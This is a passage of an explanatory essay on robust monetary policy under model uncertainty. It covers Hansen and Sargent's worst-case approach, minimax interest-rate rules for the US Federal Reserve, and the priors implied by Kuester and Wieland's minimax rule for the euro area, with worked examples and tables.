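If the baseline is true, the bank that fears wrong averages has a loss 49% higher than a bank with no doubts, while the bank that fears both kinds of error has a loss only 2% higher. These two banks' fears are equally hard to reject with data, so the detection error probability is a poor guide to how much caution raises the loss. Dennis and colleagues attribute most of the gap to expected future shocks to household preferences. When they take those out of the model, fearing both kinds of error raises the loss more than fearing wrong averages does. They do not report how the ordinary policy would perform if the worst case were true, which we would need to know to decide whether caution is worth a 49% higher loss.

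The robust bank in this model responds more actively to shocks, the opposite of what Dennis found in his earlier study. Telling central banks in general that doubt should make them bolder or more timid would therefore be unwise.

### Whose fears are they?

After Dennis told them about the fault, Hansen and Sargent acknowledged it and changed the problem in the 2007 manuscript of their book *Robustness*. In the new version, the feared errors also affect how much inflation and consumption differ from what the public expected. Dennis proved that the shadow prices then follow the same equations whether or not the errors occur, so the 2003 procedure gives the right answer.

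After the change, the bank in his simpler model still fears longer markup shocks, but its robust policy is, surprisingly, identical to the ordinary one for every value of θ. Even if a critic showed that this worst case was ridiculous, the bank would have no reason to change its policy. In the model with slow wages, the fear does affect policy, mostly through the bank's promises.

Dennis distinguished the two versions by what the bank thinks the public believes. He wrote that in the original version the bank expects the public to use the baseline, while in the new one it fears that the public will use the worst-case model. Hansen and Sargent (2011) replied in a draft, *Two views of a robust Ramsey planner*, that his calculation for the original version has the public using the worst-case model, the reverse of what he described. They admitted finding it hard to keep track of the public's beliefs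 in most of this work. They called their own 2003 paper "flawed" and said that the revised chapter contained a sign error.

A small numerical example can check the disputed sign. Suppose a one-unit shock raises inflation by 2 points, and the bank fears the next shock will average 0.1 while the public expects zero. The bank should then expect inflation to be 0.2 points above the public's forecast. The 2007 version adds this amount and the 2011 draft subtracts it. Adding it looks right for a public that trusts the baseline, so the mistake may well be in the correction. If so, Dennis reversed the two descriptions.

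This matters for anyone who wants to judge a worst-case model, because a belief that would be odd for a central bank might be quite reasonable for a household. Economists have made at least four different assumptions:

- The public shares the bank's fears. Giordani and Söderlind assume that it has the same objectives, baseline and θ, largely because this simplifies the solution. Hansen and Sargent object that a firm would worry about its own profits and so would arrive at a different worst case.
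- The public knows the true model and the bank does not. The worst case is then the bank's cautious guess about what the public knows.
- The public trusts the baseline and only the bank doubts it.
- The bank trusts its own model of the shocks but doubts that the public's expectations agree with it. Woodford (2010), in *Robustly Optimal Monetary Policy with Near-Rational Expectations*, studied this case and found that the bank should tie its policy more closely to past events than it would if expectations were rational.

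Hansen and Sargent (2012), in *Three types of ambiguity*, computed a separate robust policy and worst-case model for each of three types of doubt. Kwon (2014), in *Essays on robust optimal policy under ambiguity*, studied three types that match the last three assumptions in the list and found that each ties policy more closely to the past. But the type of doubt qualitatively changes how inflation and output respond to a new cost shock, so a central bank that mistakes one type for another could get its initial response wrong.

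The second assumption causes particular trouble for Good's test. Hansen and Sargent say that their worst-case model is a device for designing policy and does not predict what the public believes. The bank will therefore observe inflation that differs from what the worst-case model implies and continue as before, because many different beliefs could have produced the same inflation. This is consistent, but it exempts the worst-case model from evidence that would normally count against a model.

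*How Robustness Can Lower the Cost of Discretion* (Dennis, 2007), a later study of a bank that cannot make binding promises, makes the beliefs easier to follow. It treats the worst-case equilibrium as what the bank believes and the approximating equilibrium as what the public believes. At a detection error probability of 10%, the bank fears that 54.5% of a supply shock will remain after one quarter, instead of 50%. This small change noticeably raises its inflation forecast, and the bank responds to supply shocks with interest rates about a third higher. The public sees this and expects steadier inflation than under an ordinary bank.

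In this case the bank's caution improves results even if the baseline is true. A bank that cannot make promises normally does too little to stabilize inflation, and caution pushes it to do more. Dennis found this benefit over a wide range of parameter values, though not all, and suggested a country might gain by appointing a suitably pessimistic central banker. Such a banker's worst case could fail Good's test and still lead to better policy, because the public responds to what the bank does, whether or not its reasons are sound.

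## Interest-rate rules for the United States: an implausible worst case found and traced

A central bank that doubts its model might respond to news more or less strongly than it otherwise would. The first economists to compute robust interest-rate rules for the US Federal Reserve mostly concluded that it should respond more strongly. This seemed to contradict William Brainard's well-known 1967 argument for caution.

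Suppose inflation is 2 points above target, and each one-point rise in the interest rate lowers it by 1 point on average. A bank that knew this effect exactly would raise the rate by 2 points. But suppose the effect is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then a larger rise also makes the outcome less predictable. If the bank raises the rate by r, its expected squared miss has two parts that depend on r:

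(2 − r)² + 0.25r²

The sum is smallest when r is 1.6. The bank leaves 0.4 points of excess inflation on average, because removing that excess would add too much variance. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, summarized the lesson as "estimate what you should do, and then do less".

Brainard's caution comes from uncertainty about the effect of the bank's own actions. Barlevy points out that independent uncertainty about other influences on inflation would leave the best response at 2 points, because the bank faces that uncertainty whatever it does.

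### Bold rules from a small model

Many of the early calculations used a two-equation model of the US economy that Glenn Rudebusch and Lars Svensson had estimated from postwar quarterly data. Here π is inflation and y is the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain:

πₜ₊₁ = 0.70πₜ − 0.10πₜ₋₁ + 0.28πₜ₋₂ + 0.12πₜ₋₃ + 0.14yₜ + shock

yₜ₊₁ = 1.16yₜ − 0.25yₜ₋₁ − 0.10 × (real interest rate) + shock

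The real interest rate is the average interest rate over the past year minus average inflation. The four coefficients on past inflation sum to one, so inflation does not tend to return to target by itself. If output runs 1% above the sustainable level for a year, inflation ends up about 0.3 points higher and stays there until the bank acts.

The bank follows a rule with two numbers. One is how far it raises its interest rate for each point of inflation above target, and the other is how far it raises it for each point of the output gap. John Taylor had proposed 1.5 and 0.5 in 1993. Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, computed robust rules of this type for several kinds of error:

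| What the bank guards against | Response to inflation | Response to output gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.71 | 1.58 |
| Any errors and shocks of limited average size | 6.42 | 2.75 |
| Any errors and shocks of limited size in each period | 4.80 | 3.33 |
| Changing errors anywhere in the model | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Changing errors only in how interest rates affect output and output affects inflation | 3.0 | 1.73 |

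The most aggressive of these rules would raise the interest rate by 6.4 points for each point of extra inflation, over four times as much as Taylor's rule. Adding moderate noise to the inflation and output data reduced that figure only slightly, to between 5.8 and 6.2. The rules became less aggressive as Onatski and Stock defined the errors more narrowly. When the errors were one-time mistakes in the equations, the rules that could withstand the largest errors responded less to inflation than the ordinary rule did.

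Onatski and Stock explained the bold rules by describing a situation that a central bank would particularly dislike, in which the economy is unstable and interest rates have almost no effect on it. Only a very strong response would help then, but it would cause needless volatility if the model were about right. However, the estimated effect of the real interest rate on output is 0.10, with a standard error of 0.03, so an effect near zero is more than three standard errors away.

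They preferred minimax to assigning probabilities because a realistic model has too many parameters for policymakers to state a belief about each. Treating all values as equally likely doesn't avoid the problem, since the result depends on how the economist parameterizes the model. Policymakers may also fear a breakdown from a source that nobody can yet identify.

Barlevy shows that planning for the worst case does not by itself make policy bold. In the earlier example, the bank faces inflation that is 2 points too high. If it knows only that a one-point rise in the interest rate lowers inflation by between 0.5 and 2.5 points, it minimizes its largest possible miss by raising the rate 1.33 points, which is more cautious than Brainard's answer. If raising the rate might have no effect or even increase inflation, the robust policy is to leave the rate unchanged.

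Uncertainty about how long disturbances last has the opposite effect. Suppose the share of a disturbance that carries over to the next period is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8, and the bank must offset it in advance by a fixed fraction. If the bank knew that the share was 0.6, it would offset 0.6. The robust fraction is 0.64, because the bank's errors last longer, and so add more to its loss, when the share is high. A bank that instead considered every value in the range equally likely, and minimized its average loss, would choose 0.63. In this example, most of the increase above 0.6 comes from uncertainty about the share, and the rest comes from minimizing the worst-case loss instead of the average.

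### What Sims wanted from a worst case

*Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (Sims, 2001) challenged both the reasoning behind these rules and the choice of uncertainties. Sims started from the sure-thing principle, under which someone who would prefer one action to another however an uncertain event turned out should also prefer it before knowing the outcome. Minimax can violate this principle. A person who applies minimax afresh to each of a series of choices may make choices that fit no single set of probabilities, and someone else could then offer bets that together are certain to lose that person money. Sims saw no reason to recommend making decisions this way to a central bank.

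Sims still thought minimax useful as a shortcut. Nobody writes down a belief about every feature of the economy, and a bank that follows a sensible-looking procedure may never notice that the procedure implies beliefs the bank would firmly reject. A minimax calculation produces a set of beliefs to consider, which might be close to the bank's own and yet support a very different interest rate. Sims wanted the bank to compare them, whenever possible, with beliefs it had assessed more directly, and to discard any that "obviously make no sense". This is close to Good's test, but adds a separate assessment of beliefs to compare the worst case against.

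Barlevy replies that accepting the sure-thing principle is a matter of taste. Many people break it in experiments when they avoid bets with unknown odds, and some stick to their choice after hearing the objection. He also points out that the comparison is not always possible. For the hiker lost in the forest, no probabilities for the road's location would make the minimax path the shortest on average, so there is no implied belief to inspect.

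Sims thought that economists were less likely to produce a senseless worst case than one that was too tame. They were letting the adversary alter features of the model that were convenient to alter and that nobody much disputed, while fixing more important ones by assumption. He named two:

- **The long-run trade-off.** Economists did not know whether steady, modestly higher inflation raises output in the long run, lowers it or does neither. Sims found weak evidence on both sides. The model that Onatski and Stock used rules out any long-run trade-off, and their bank dislikes extra output as much as lost output.
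- **The zero bound.** A central bank cannot push its interest rate much below zero. If prices start to fall while the rate is near zero, the bank may lose control of them, and the outcome then depends on government taxes and spending. All three of the robust-policy papers that Sims examined left this out.

The zero bound matters a great deal for bold rules. If the interest rate is normally 5%, a rule with an inflation response of 6.42 would require a negative rate once inflation fell about 0.8 points below target. The model has no zero bound, so the adversary could not exploit one. Sims wrote that he was unsure how dangerous the zero bound was for the United States. The Federal Reserve lowered its rate almost to zero in December 2008 and kept it there for seven years.

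Sims also found that the usual way of writing these models hides some of the effect of uncertainty. Economists express each variable as a deviation from its normal level, which they take as known. In Brainard's problem, with an average effect of 1 and a variance of 0.04, the best response is the disturbance divided by 1.04. If the disturbance is normally 10 and fluctuates by 1, uncertainty lowers the normal policy setting by 0.38 but the response to a fluctuation by only 0.04. An economist who wrote the model in deviations would find only the second effect, which is a tenth the size of the first.

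He suspected that economists leave out the largest uncertainties because these are publicly disputed. Economists hesitate to put probabilities on such questions and often simply assert their own side's view.

### Estimating the model's errors

Alexei Onatski later worked with Noah Williams to measure how wrong the Rudebusch-Svensson model might be. *Modeling Model Uncertainty* (Onatski and Williams, 2003) begins with a warning about robust rules computed without this measurement. Hansen and Sargent's approach represents every error in a model as an extra shock of limited size. Onatski and Williams computed a rule for the most fearful bank that this approach allows, with responses of 3.10 to inflation and 1.41 to output, each with a short delay. They then re-estimated the model with a few extra lags and looked for nearby versions in which the rule failed.

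Onatski and Williams found an economy surprisingly close to the re-estimated model that the "extremely robust" rule makes unstable. It is inside the 20% confidence region around that model, about as close as the original Rudebusch-Svensson model is. In this economy, a higher real interest rate lowers output by 0.51 in the next quarter instead of the re-estimated 0.32, and more of the effect reverses afterwards. Taylor's milder rule kept the economy stable throughout the 60% region. As Brainard explained, if a central bank misjudges the effect of interest rates, its error grows with how far it moves them. Bold rules therefore look safer than they are when the adversary can only add shocks of a fixed total size. The example is extreme, since Onatski and Williams set θ as low as it would go and did not check the detection error probability.

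To measure the uncertainty, they took the model's errors on past data and estimated how far these could be predicted from inflation, output, interest rates and earlier errors. They did the same for the first official figures on inflation and output, which statisticians later revise. The estimates allowed for wrong coefficients or missing lags, shocks that last longer than the model assumes, and poor data. They then simulated 5,000 versions of the errors that were consistent with the record.

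Onatski and Williams used these draws to find the rule with the lowest average loss, which is the Bayesian approach, and to build a larger set of models for minimax. Any movement in the economy can be split into cycles of different lengths, and an error can matter more for slow cycles than for fast ones. For each type of error at each cycle length, they drew a circle that contained half of the draws. The adversary could choose any model that stayed within all the circles. The loss was squared inflation plus the squared output gap plus half the squared interest rate, each measured as a distance from normal.

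At first the minimax calculation gave no advice at all, because for every rule the set contained a model that made the economy unstable. Onatski and Williams therefore added a prior belief that such models are unlikely. They chose it so that about 90% of models drawn from the prior alone would be stable under Taylor's rule. Their results were:

| Errors the bank considers | Loss it minimizes | Response to inflation | Response to output gap | Loss |
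|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Expected | 2.10 | 1.20 | 27.4 |
| All, with no prior belief about stability | Average | 1.75 | 0.25 | 36.0 |
| All, with no prior belief about stability | Worst case | No rule works | No rule works | Infinite |
| All, with instability unlikely | Average | 2.75 | 1.25 | 29.7 |
| All, with instability unlikely | Worst case | 2.00 | 1.00 | 79.1 |

Without the prior belief, the Bayesian rule is much more cautious than the ordinary rule, as Brainard would have expected. Adding the prior makes it slightly bolder than the ordinary rule, because a strong response then does badly in fewer models. The difference matters little, because the ordinary rule's average loss across the same models is 33.1, only 11% above the minimum.

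Minimax appealed to Onatski and Stock partly because policymakers would not have to state prior beliefs. Here, however, the method gave an answer only after Onatski and Williams had supplied a prior.

### Finding the source of the worst case

A loss of 79.1 does not look absurd. In a conference draft of *Modeling Model Uncertainty*, Onatski and Williams (2002) mentioned Sims's suggestion of examining the worst-case model and also proposed a quicker check based on the size of the loss. They judged a worst-case loss of up to about 80 plausible because it meant that inflation and output would vary about twice as much as they had historically. The draft used a slightly different loss, but the 2003 worst case would seem to pass this check, since 79.1 is 2.9 times the loss with no errors, which corresponds to variations about 1.7 times as large.

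Onatski and Williams plotted how much each cycle length contributed to the loss under the worst-case model, the original model and the middle half of the estimated models. Under the ordinary rule, losses in all the models were highest for very slow movements, and the worst-case model's losses were far outside the range of the middle half. The worst case arose from the way inflation accumulates. If output stays slightly too high for many years, inflation keeps climbing, and the data contain little information about movements that slow. A rule that responds more strongly suppresses these slow movements but makes ordinary booms and recessions worse.

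Part of this worst case came from the circles. At each cycle length, a complex number describes an error. Its size represents the strength of the effect and its angle represents the delay. The estimated errors all had only a few lags, and a delay of a few quarters is negligible in a very slow cycle, so the draws for slow cycles fell almost exactly along a line. A circle around a line also contains many points far from the line, and the adversary could choose them. Onatski and Williams illustrate this with a cycle of about 157 years. A point well off the line represents an error whose effect is out of step by a large part of the cycle, and a quarter of that cycle is 39 years. Nothing in the estimates suggested such an error, and central banks have no reason to fear one.

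Another problem was that Rudebusch and Svensson had built the model to explain short-run fluctuations, and had subtracted the average from each variable before estimating the model. It does not explain why average inflation or growth might change over decades. Onatski and Williams thought that using it to study very slow movements was "pushing the model too far".

They therefore repeated the calculations with errors only in cycles of 6 to 32 quarters, roughly the length of a business cycle:

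| Loss the bank minimizes | Rule for errors at all cycle lengths | Loss | Rule for business-cycle errors only | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.73 and 1.18 | 29.6 | 2.64 and 1.08 | 26.3 |
| Worst case | 2.00 and 1.00 | 79.1 | 1.50 and 0.50 | 27.9 |

The new minimax rule has exactly the coefficients that Taylor proposed. This match supports Taylor's rule less than it seems to, because Onatski and Williams had chosen their prior by reference to that rule. However, the same prior gave a different rule when they included slow movements. The worst-case loss fell from 79.1 to 27.9 because the worst case is now taken over fewer models, not because policy improved.

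Onatski and Williams conclude that earlier robust rules were probably bold because they overemphasized slow-moving uncertainty. Their 2003 results are only indirect evidence for this, since even their minimax rule for all cycle lengths was slightly milder than the ordinary rule. The 2002 draft has better evidence because it considers one source of error at a time and separates slow cycles, longer than 32 quarters, from business cycles. With no errors, the best responses in the draft are 2.4 and 1.5, and the loss is 13.1.

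| Source of error | Robust rule, slow cycles only | Worst-case loss | Robust rule, business cycles only | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of output on inflation | 3.6 and 3.0 | 82.7 | 2.2 and 1.6 | 20.8 |
| Effect of interest rates on output | 2.9 and 3.1 | 53.4 | 1.9 and 1.0 | 24.4 |
| Inflation figures that miss part of true inflation | 3.8 and 2.9 | 37.8 | 2.4 and 1.8 | 21.2 |

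Slow-moving errors make all three rules respond much more strongly than the ordinary one, while business-cycle errors leave their responses close to the ordinary rule's or weaker. This fits Barlevy's example of uncertain persistence, in which the bank responds more strongly because lasting deviations do more harm. Slow movements may not explain the response of 6.42 that Onatski and Stock found, however, because the bank in their study guarded against unrestricted shocks as well as errors in the model.

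Onatski and Williams had good reason to reject the worst case, but not to assume, as they then did, that the model makes no errors about slow movements. The problem with the circles justified replacing them with a shape that fits the draws. The Bayesian calculation, which did not use the circles, still favored a rule slightly bolder than the ordinary one, with or without slow-moving errors. If the model is unsuited to long-run questions, the bank's uncertainty about the long run is greater. Onatski and Williams acknowledge that studying the long run seriously would require a fuller model.

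One of the most important gaps Sims had found also concerned the long run. Onatski and Williams assumed that there is no long-run trade-off between inflation and output, and then removed the slow movements in which such a trade-off would appear. They allowed for the zero bound to a limited extent by penalizing interest-rate movements, since one justification for the penalty is that large movements risk taking the rate to zero. The penalty makes low rates unattractive, but it does not represent what happens when the central bank cannot cut further. Their rule is therefore robust to errors that matter over a few years, but a central bank would need some other way to consider a deflationary trap.

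### The edge of the set

Onatski and Williams call their choice of circles that contain half the draws arbitrary. Svensson (2000), in *Robust Control Made Simple*, shows why such choices can determine the answer. In his example, the bank controls the output gap directly but knows only a range for how much of this period's inflation carries over to the next and a range for how strongly output affects inflation. For any policy, the worst model puts both values at an extreme of their ranges. A bank that cares enough about output acts as if inflation were as persistent as possible and output affected it as weakly as possible.

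To see how much the edge matters, suppose that the bank cares equally about inflation and output. It believes that the effect of output is between 0.1 and 0.3 and that the carryover is at least 0.80, but it is unsure where to set the upper limit on the carryover. If it knew that the values were 0.20 and 0.90, it would reduce output by 0.55% for each point of inflation. Svensson's formulas give these robust responses:

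| Highest carryover the bank considers | Output reduction per point of inflation | Extra loss if the true values are 0.20 and 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.58% | Less than 1% |
| 1.00 | 0.95% | 11% |
| 1.05 | 1.53% | 49% |

Raising the upper limit from 0.95 to 1.05 more than doubles the response, even though the bank's best guess stays the same. Supporters of robust control had presented it as needing fewer prior assumptions than the Bayesian approach. Svensson answers that the limits are themselves prior assumptions, and that a Bayesian might consider the models at the edge extremely unlikely. He adds that a bank would do better to observe the economy and learn before committing itself forever. Onatski and Williams make the stronger point in their 2002 draft that, for any rule, an economist can construct a set of models against which that rule is the best.

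Barlevy replies that economists turned to minimax for cases where the policymaker cannot assign probabilities, and without probabilities nobody can show that the worst case is unlikely. He also argues that a rule designed for the worst case usually works well in similar cases, because losses tend to change gradually from one model to the next.

The second reply has some merit. When the highest carryover is 1.00, the robust response increases the loss by 11% if the true values are 0.20 and 0.90, and reduces it by 14% if the worst case is true. But Barlevy himself describes a case where a tiny change in the set changes the policy completely. Suppose again that inflation is 2 points too high, and that a one-point rise in the interest rate lowers it by between 0.01 and 2.99 points. The robust bank raises its rate by 1.33 points. If the range is instead −0.01 to 3.01, it does nothing. With the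 first range, doing nothing would increase the worst-case squared miss by only about 1%. Yet if the true effect is 1.5, the 1.33-point rise would remove all the excess inflation.

The first reply works only if the policymaker has no idea which models are more likely. Setting the limit at 1.00 rather than 1.05 already requires a judgment about plausibility, so a policymaker who does so has little reason not to judge the worst case too. Onatski and Williams also had 5,000 draws from the data, which showed that their worst case was far from most of the estimated models. Replacing the fixed limit with a penalty removes the sharp cutoff, but someone still has to choose θ. A bank can at least repeat the calculation with several limits and examine each worst case, or work out which beliefs about a short list of models would justify its rule, as Keith Kuester and Volker Wieland later did for the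 euro area.

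## Monetary policy for the euro area: recovering the prior behind a minimax rule

When eleven countries adopted the euro in January 1999, the European Central Bank (ECB) had to set one interest rate for an economy with no history of its own. Its first president, Willem Duisenberg, warned that past economic relationships might change with the new currency and that comparable data from the member countries were scarce. Economists at the bank added up national figures to create a synthetic history of the euro area and used it to estimate several models. Kuester and Wieland (2008), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, looked for an interest-rate rule that worked acceptably in four of these models. Because Sims had warned that minimax rules may imply unreasonable beliefs, they also worked out what a central bank would have to believe to choose their rule.

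### Four accounts of inflation

The models differ most in how long inflation persists after a disturbance:

- In the Area-Wide model, which the ECB used in its forecasting, people form expectations mostly from the past. After a surprise rise in the interest rate, inflation takes more than five years to reach its lowest point.
- The Fuhrer-Moore model is one of two small models by Günter Coenen and Volker Wieland. People look ahead, but wage contracts give considerable weight to past inflation, so inflation persists for a fairly long time.
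- The Taylor-contract model is the other Coenen-Wieland model. It has a different kind of wage contract, and inflation largely settles within four to six quarters.
- In the Smets-Wouters model, households and firms plan ahead and optimize. Inflation fades about as quickly as in the Taylor-contract model.

The data could not settle this disagreement. Kuester and Wieland calculated how strongly inflation depends on past inflation in each model, and almost all the results fell within a 95% confidence band around the estimates from the data.

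They considered rules that set the interest rate from three things: last quarter's interest rate, inflation over the past year, and the output gap. The bank's loss is the variance of inflation, plus half the variance of the change in the interest rate, plus the variance of the output gap multiplied by 0, 0.5 or 1. An earlier version of the study, Kuester and Wieland (2005), gives the size of the losses. With a weight of 0.5 on output, they are:

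| Rule | Response to last rate, inflation, output | Loss in Fuhrer-Moore | Loss in Taylor-contract | Loss in Smets-Wouters | Loss in Area-Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for Fuhrer-Moore | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| Best for Taylor-contract | 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 | 8.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Best for Smets-Wouters | 1.0, 0.2, 0.8 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 10.1 |
| Best for Area-Wide | 0.4, 0.6, 1.3 | 11.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
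| Best on average, equal weights | 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Minimax | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 4.2 |

The Smets-Wouters rule keeps raising the interest rate for as long as inflation is too high. This works well when people foresee the increases and adjust at once. In the Area-Wide model, people do not foresee the increases, and by the time inflation responds, the bank has raised the rate much too far. If the bank gives no weight to output, the best rule for the Smets-Wouters model makes the Area-Wide economy unstable.

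With a weight of 1 on output, the best rule for the Area-Wide model also performs badly in both Coenen-Wieland models. It eventually raises the interest rate by only about 0.8 points for each point of inflation, apart from its response to output. This is too weak to anchor expectations in those models, so inflation could rise simply because people expected it to.

### From a minimax rule to a prior

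To find the minimax rule, Kuester and Wieland restated the problem as a search for the lowest possible ceiling M on the losses in the four models:

choose the rule x and the ceiling M to minimize M, subject to Lₘ(x) ≤ M for every model m

Here Lₘ(x) is the loss from rule x in model m. Software that solves such problems also calculates a number for each constraint, called a multiplier, which measures how much that constraint is holding the ceiling up. If we write qₘ for the multiplier on model m, three things are true at the solution:

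1. The multipliers are never negative, and they sum to one.
2. A model whose loss is below the ceiling has a multiplier of zero.
3. If we change the rule slightly, the resulting changes in the losses, weighted by the multipliers, sum to zero.

The first property lets us read the multipliers as probabilities. The third property is the condition a Bayesian with those probabilities would use to find the rule with the lowest expected loss. The multipliers are therefore the implied prior, and the economist gets them without further work.

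For example, suppose a rule is a single number x. Its loss is 5 + x² in model A and 3 + (x − 2)² in model B. Both losses equal 5.25 at x = 0.5, and moving x either way raises one of them, so this is the minimax rule. At that point, a small increase in x raises the loss in A at a rate of 1 and lowers the loss in B at a rate of 3. These effects cancel if A has 75% of the weight and B has 25%. A Bayesian with those weights would also choose 0.5, whereas one who weighted the models equally would choose 1.

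Suppose the loss in A is 8 + x² instead. The extra 3 is damage that no rule can prevent, so a Bayesian with equal weights would still choose x = 1. But the minimax rule becomes x = 0, the best rule for A, and the implied prior puts 100% on A.

In slides discussing the study, Swanson (2006) asked whether such priors are unique and whether they are valid only locally. With four models and a rule defined by three numbers, there are three conditions and three free weights, so normally only one prior fits. With more models, many priors could fit.

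The other doubt is justified in principle. A local minimum of the minimax problem need not be a local minimum for the Bayesian, although Kuester and Wieland state that it is. If two models give losses of x − x² and −x − x², the minimax rule near zero is x = 0, and the implied weights are equal. The average loss is then −x², which is highest at zero, so a Bayesian with those weights would prefer any other value of x. This failure is unlikely for the euro area, where the minimax rule is almost the best rule for one of the models. An economist can check by minimizing the weighted loss directly.

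### Ninety-nine percent on one model

The implied priors for the euro area were:

| Weight on output in the bank's loss | Fuhrer-Moore | Taylor-contract | Smets-Wouters | Area-Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 98.9% | 0 | 0 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 96.1% | 0 | 0 | 3.9% |

The Fuhrer-Moore model dominates the prior because its economy is the hardest to stabilize. Even the best rule for that model leaves a loss of 4.2, about the same as the highest loss under the minimax rule in any model. The Area-Wide model gets some weight when the central bank cares about output, because output varies more in that model and its loss then reaches that maximum too.

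With a weight of 0.5 on output, the two models have the same loss under the minimax rule, but their prior probabilities are very unequal because these probabilities depend on how quickly each loss changes as the rule changes. Moving the rule slightly toward the one that is best for the Area-Wide model would reduce the loss in that model by about 90 times as much as it would raise the loss in the Fuhrer-Moore model. A central bank that keeps the minimax rule anyway is acting as if the Fuhrer-Moore model were about 90 times as likely as the Area-Wide model.

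The steep slope also makes the minimax rule sensitive to small errors. Kuester and Wieland changed each number in the rule slightly to see what would happen if the bank failed to follow it exactly. Responding a little more to last quarter's interest rate sharply increased the loss in the Area-Wide model. The equal-weight rule was much less sensitive to such changes.

By the usual measure, full insurance seemed to have a fairly small downside. Compared with the equal-weight rule, minimax lowered the worst-case loss by 7% and raised the average loss by 6% to 17%, depending on the weight on output, an increase Kuester and Wieland called moderate. But with a weight of 0.5 on output, the loss falls by 0.3 in the Fuhrer-Moore model and rises by 1.3 in the Area-Wide model. The implied prior helps here because it shows how bad the last part of that trade-off is.

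Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, had found a similar pattern with three models of the US economy. In one of their cases, minimax reduced the highest loss from 22.5 to 21.5 but raised the loss in the Rudebusch-Svensson model from 12.7 to 21.5. They called the method's sensitivity to each model's unavoidable loss "problematic".

Kuester and Wieland thought that no sensible central banker could have put 99% probability on the Fuhrer-Moore model, and there is evidence on their side. When they ran all four models with an interest-rate rule estimated from European data, the standard deviation of inflation in the Fuhrer-Moore model was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.7 in the data (95% interval 0.4 to 1.1). The model therefore exaggerates the variability of inflation, which is the reason it controls the minimax rule. The comparison may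 be unfair to the model, however, because the comparison data start in 1984 and exclude the trend in inflation before 1999, while Coenen and Wieland estimated the model on data that go back to 1974.

Kuester and Wieland also gave each model a 25% chance at the start of 1999 and updated these probabilities with seven years of euro-area data. By the end of 2005, the probability of the Taylor-contract model had risen to about 70%, and the other three had fallen to about 10% each. These figures depend on how they removed trends from the data and on their assumption that the ECB followed one rule throughout. Still, the minimax prior gives zero weight to the model that the data made most probable. Someone who really held that prior could not have learned this from the data, because updating cannot raise a probability of zero.

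### Between equal weights and full insurance

Kuester and Wieland did not give up on insurance. They proposed that the bank minimize a blend of the expected loss and the worst-case loss:

(1 − e) × expected loss + e × largest loss

The bank chooses e, its desired degree of insurance. At e = 0 it is an ordinary Bayesian, and at e = 1 it follows minimax. The implied prior probability of each model is (1 − e) times the bank's own probability plus e times the model's weight from the worst-case part of the problem. If the bank starts with equal probabilities and sets e at 0.5, each model gets 12.5%, and the Fuhrer-Moore model gets another 50% because it is the worst case.

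To compare the results, Kuester and Wieland calculated how much the standard deviation of inflation would have to rise under a model's own best rule to do as much harm as switching to the blended rule. The last four columns show this increase in percentage points, for a weight of 0.5 on output. The models are in the same order as before: Fuhrer-Moore (FM), Taylor-contract (TC), Smets-Wouters (SW) and Area-Wide (AW).

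| Policy | Implied prior (FM, TC, SW, AW) | FM | TC | SW | AW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no insurance | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Equal weights, half insurance | 62.5%, 12.5%, 12.5%, 12.5% | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Belief in Area-Wide, half insurance | 50%, 0, 0, 50% | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Belief in Smets-Wouters, half insurance | 47.8%, 0, 50%, 2.2% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
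| Full insurance | 98.9%, 0, 0, 1.1% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.73 |

With equal starting weights, half insurance keeps most of the protection in the Fuhrer-Moore model and is much less sensitive than minimax to small errors in carrying out the rule. But if the bank believes in the Smets-Wouters model, its blended rule does as badly in the Area-Wide model as full insurance does, and small errors in carrying it out are again dangerous.

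The blend also responds to evidence, which minimax cannot do while the list of models stays the same. With the probabilities from the end of 2005 and e at 0.5, the implied prior on the Fuhrer-Moore model would be about 55%, as long as that model remained the worst case. This is still far above the 10% that the data supported. A bank could defend the difference as deliberate caution, and it would at least know how much it was adding. But Kuester and Wieland give no reason for choosing 0.5 over 0.2 or 0.8, so the bank has to choose e by comparing the implied priors and losses for several values, as they suggest.

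Swanson objected that both the original rules and the blend commit the bank forever, whatever it learns later. He thought economists should pay more attention to policies the bank revises as data arrive. He also asked what could justify a minimax bank having prior beliefs about each model's parameters but none about which model is right.

### What the list leaves out

A central banker can judge this worst case more easily than most others, because it consists of four percentages, each attached to a model with a published description and known supporters. Anyone on the bank's governing council could say whether putting 99% on the Fuhrer-Moore model is absurd, without having to interpret a technology process that depends on the bank's past promises.

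The percentages depend heavily, however, on which models are on the list. Suppose we delete the Fuhrer-Moore model and keep the weight of 0.5 on output. The best rule for the Area-Wide model gives a loss of 2.4 in that model and less in the other two that remain, so it becomes the minimax rule. The implied prior on the Area-Wide model rises from 1.1% to 100%. The bank's response to output more than doubles, and its response to last quarter's interest rate halves.

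Adalid, Coenen and colleagues (2005) also studied the euro area, but they replaced the Fuhrer-Moore model with a second backward-looking one. They found that robust rules lean heavily toward what backward-looking models require, as we would expect from deleting the Fuhrer-Moore model.

How economists measure shocks can matter as much as which models they include. Kuester and Wieland measured the shocks in the two Coenen-Wieland models over 1979 to 1998, which includes the high inflation of the early 1980s, but used 1992 to 2000 for another model. A model with shocks from calm years will seem easier to stabilize than it is, so it will have less influence on the minimax rule. The choice of period cannot explain why the Fuhrer-Moore model has more influence than the Taylor-contract model, since both use the same years, but it might affect how they compare with the other models.

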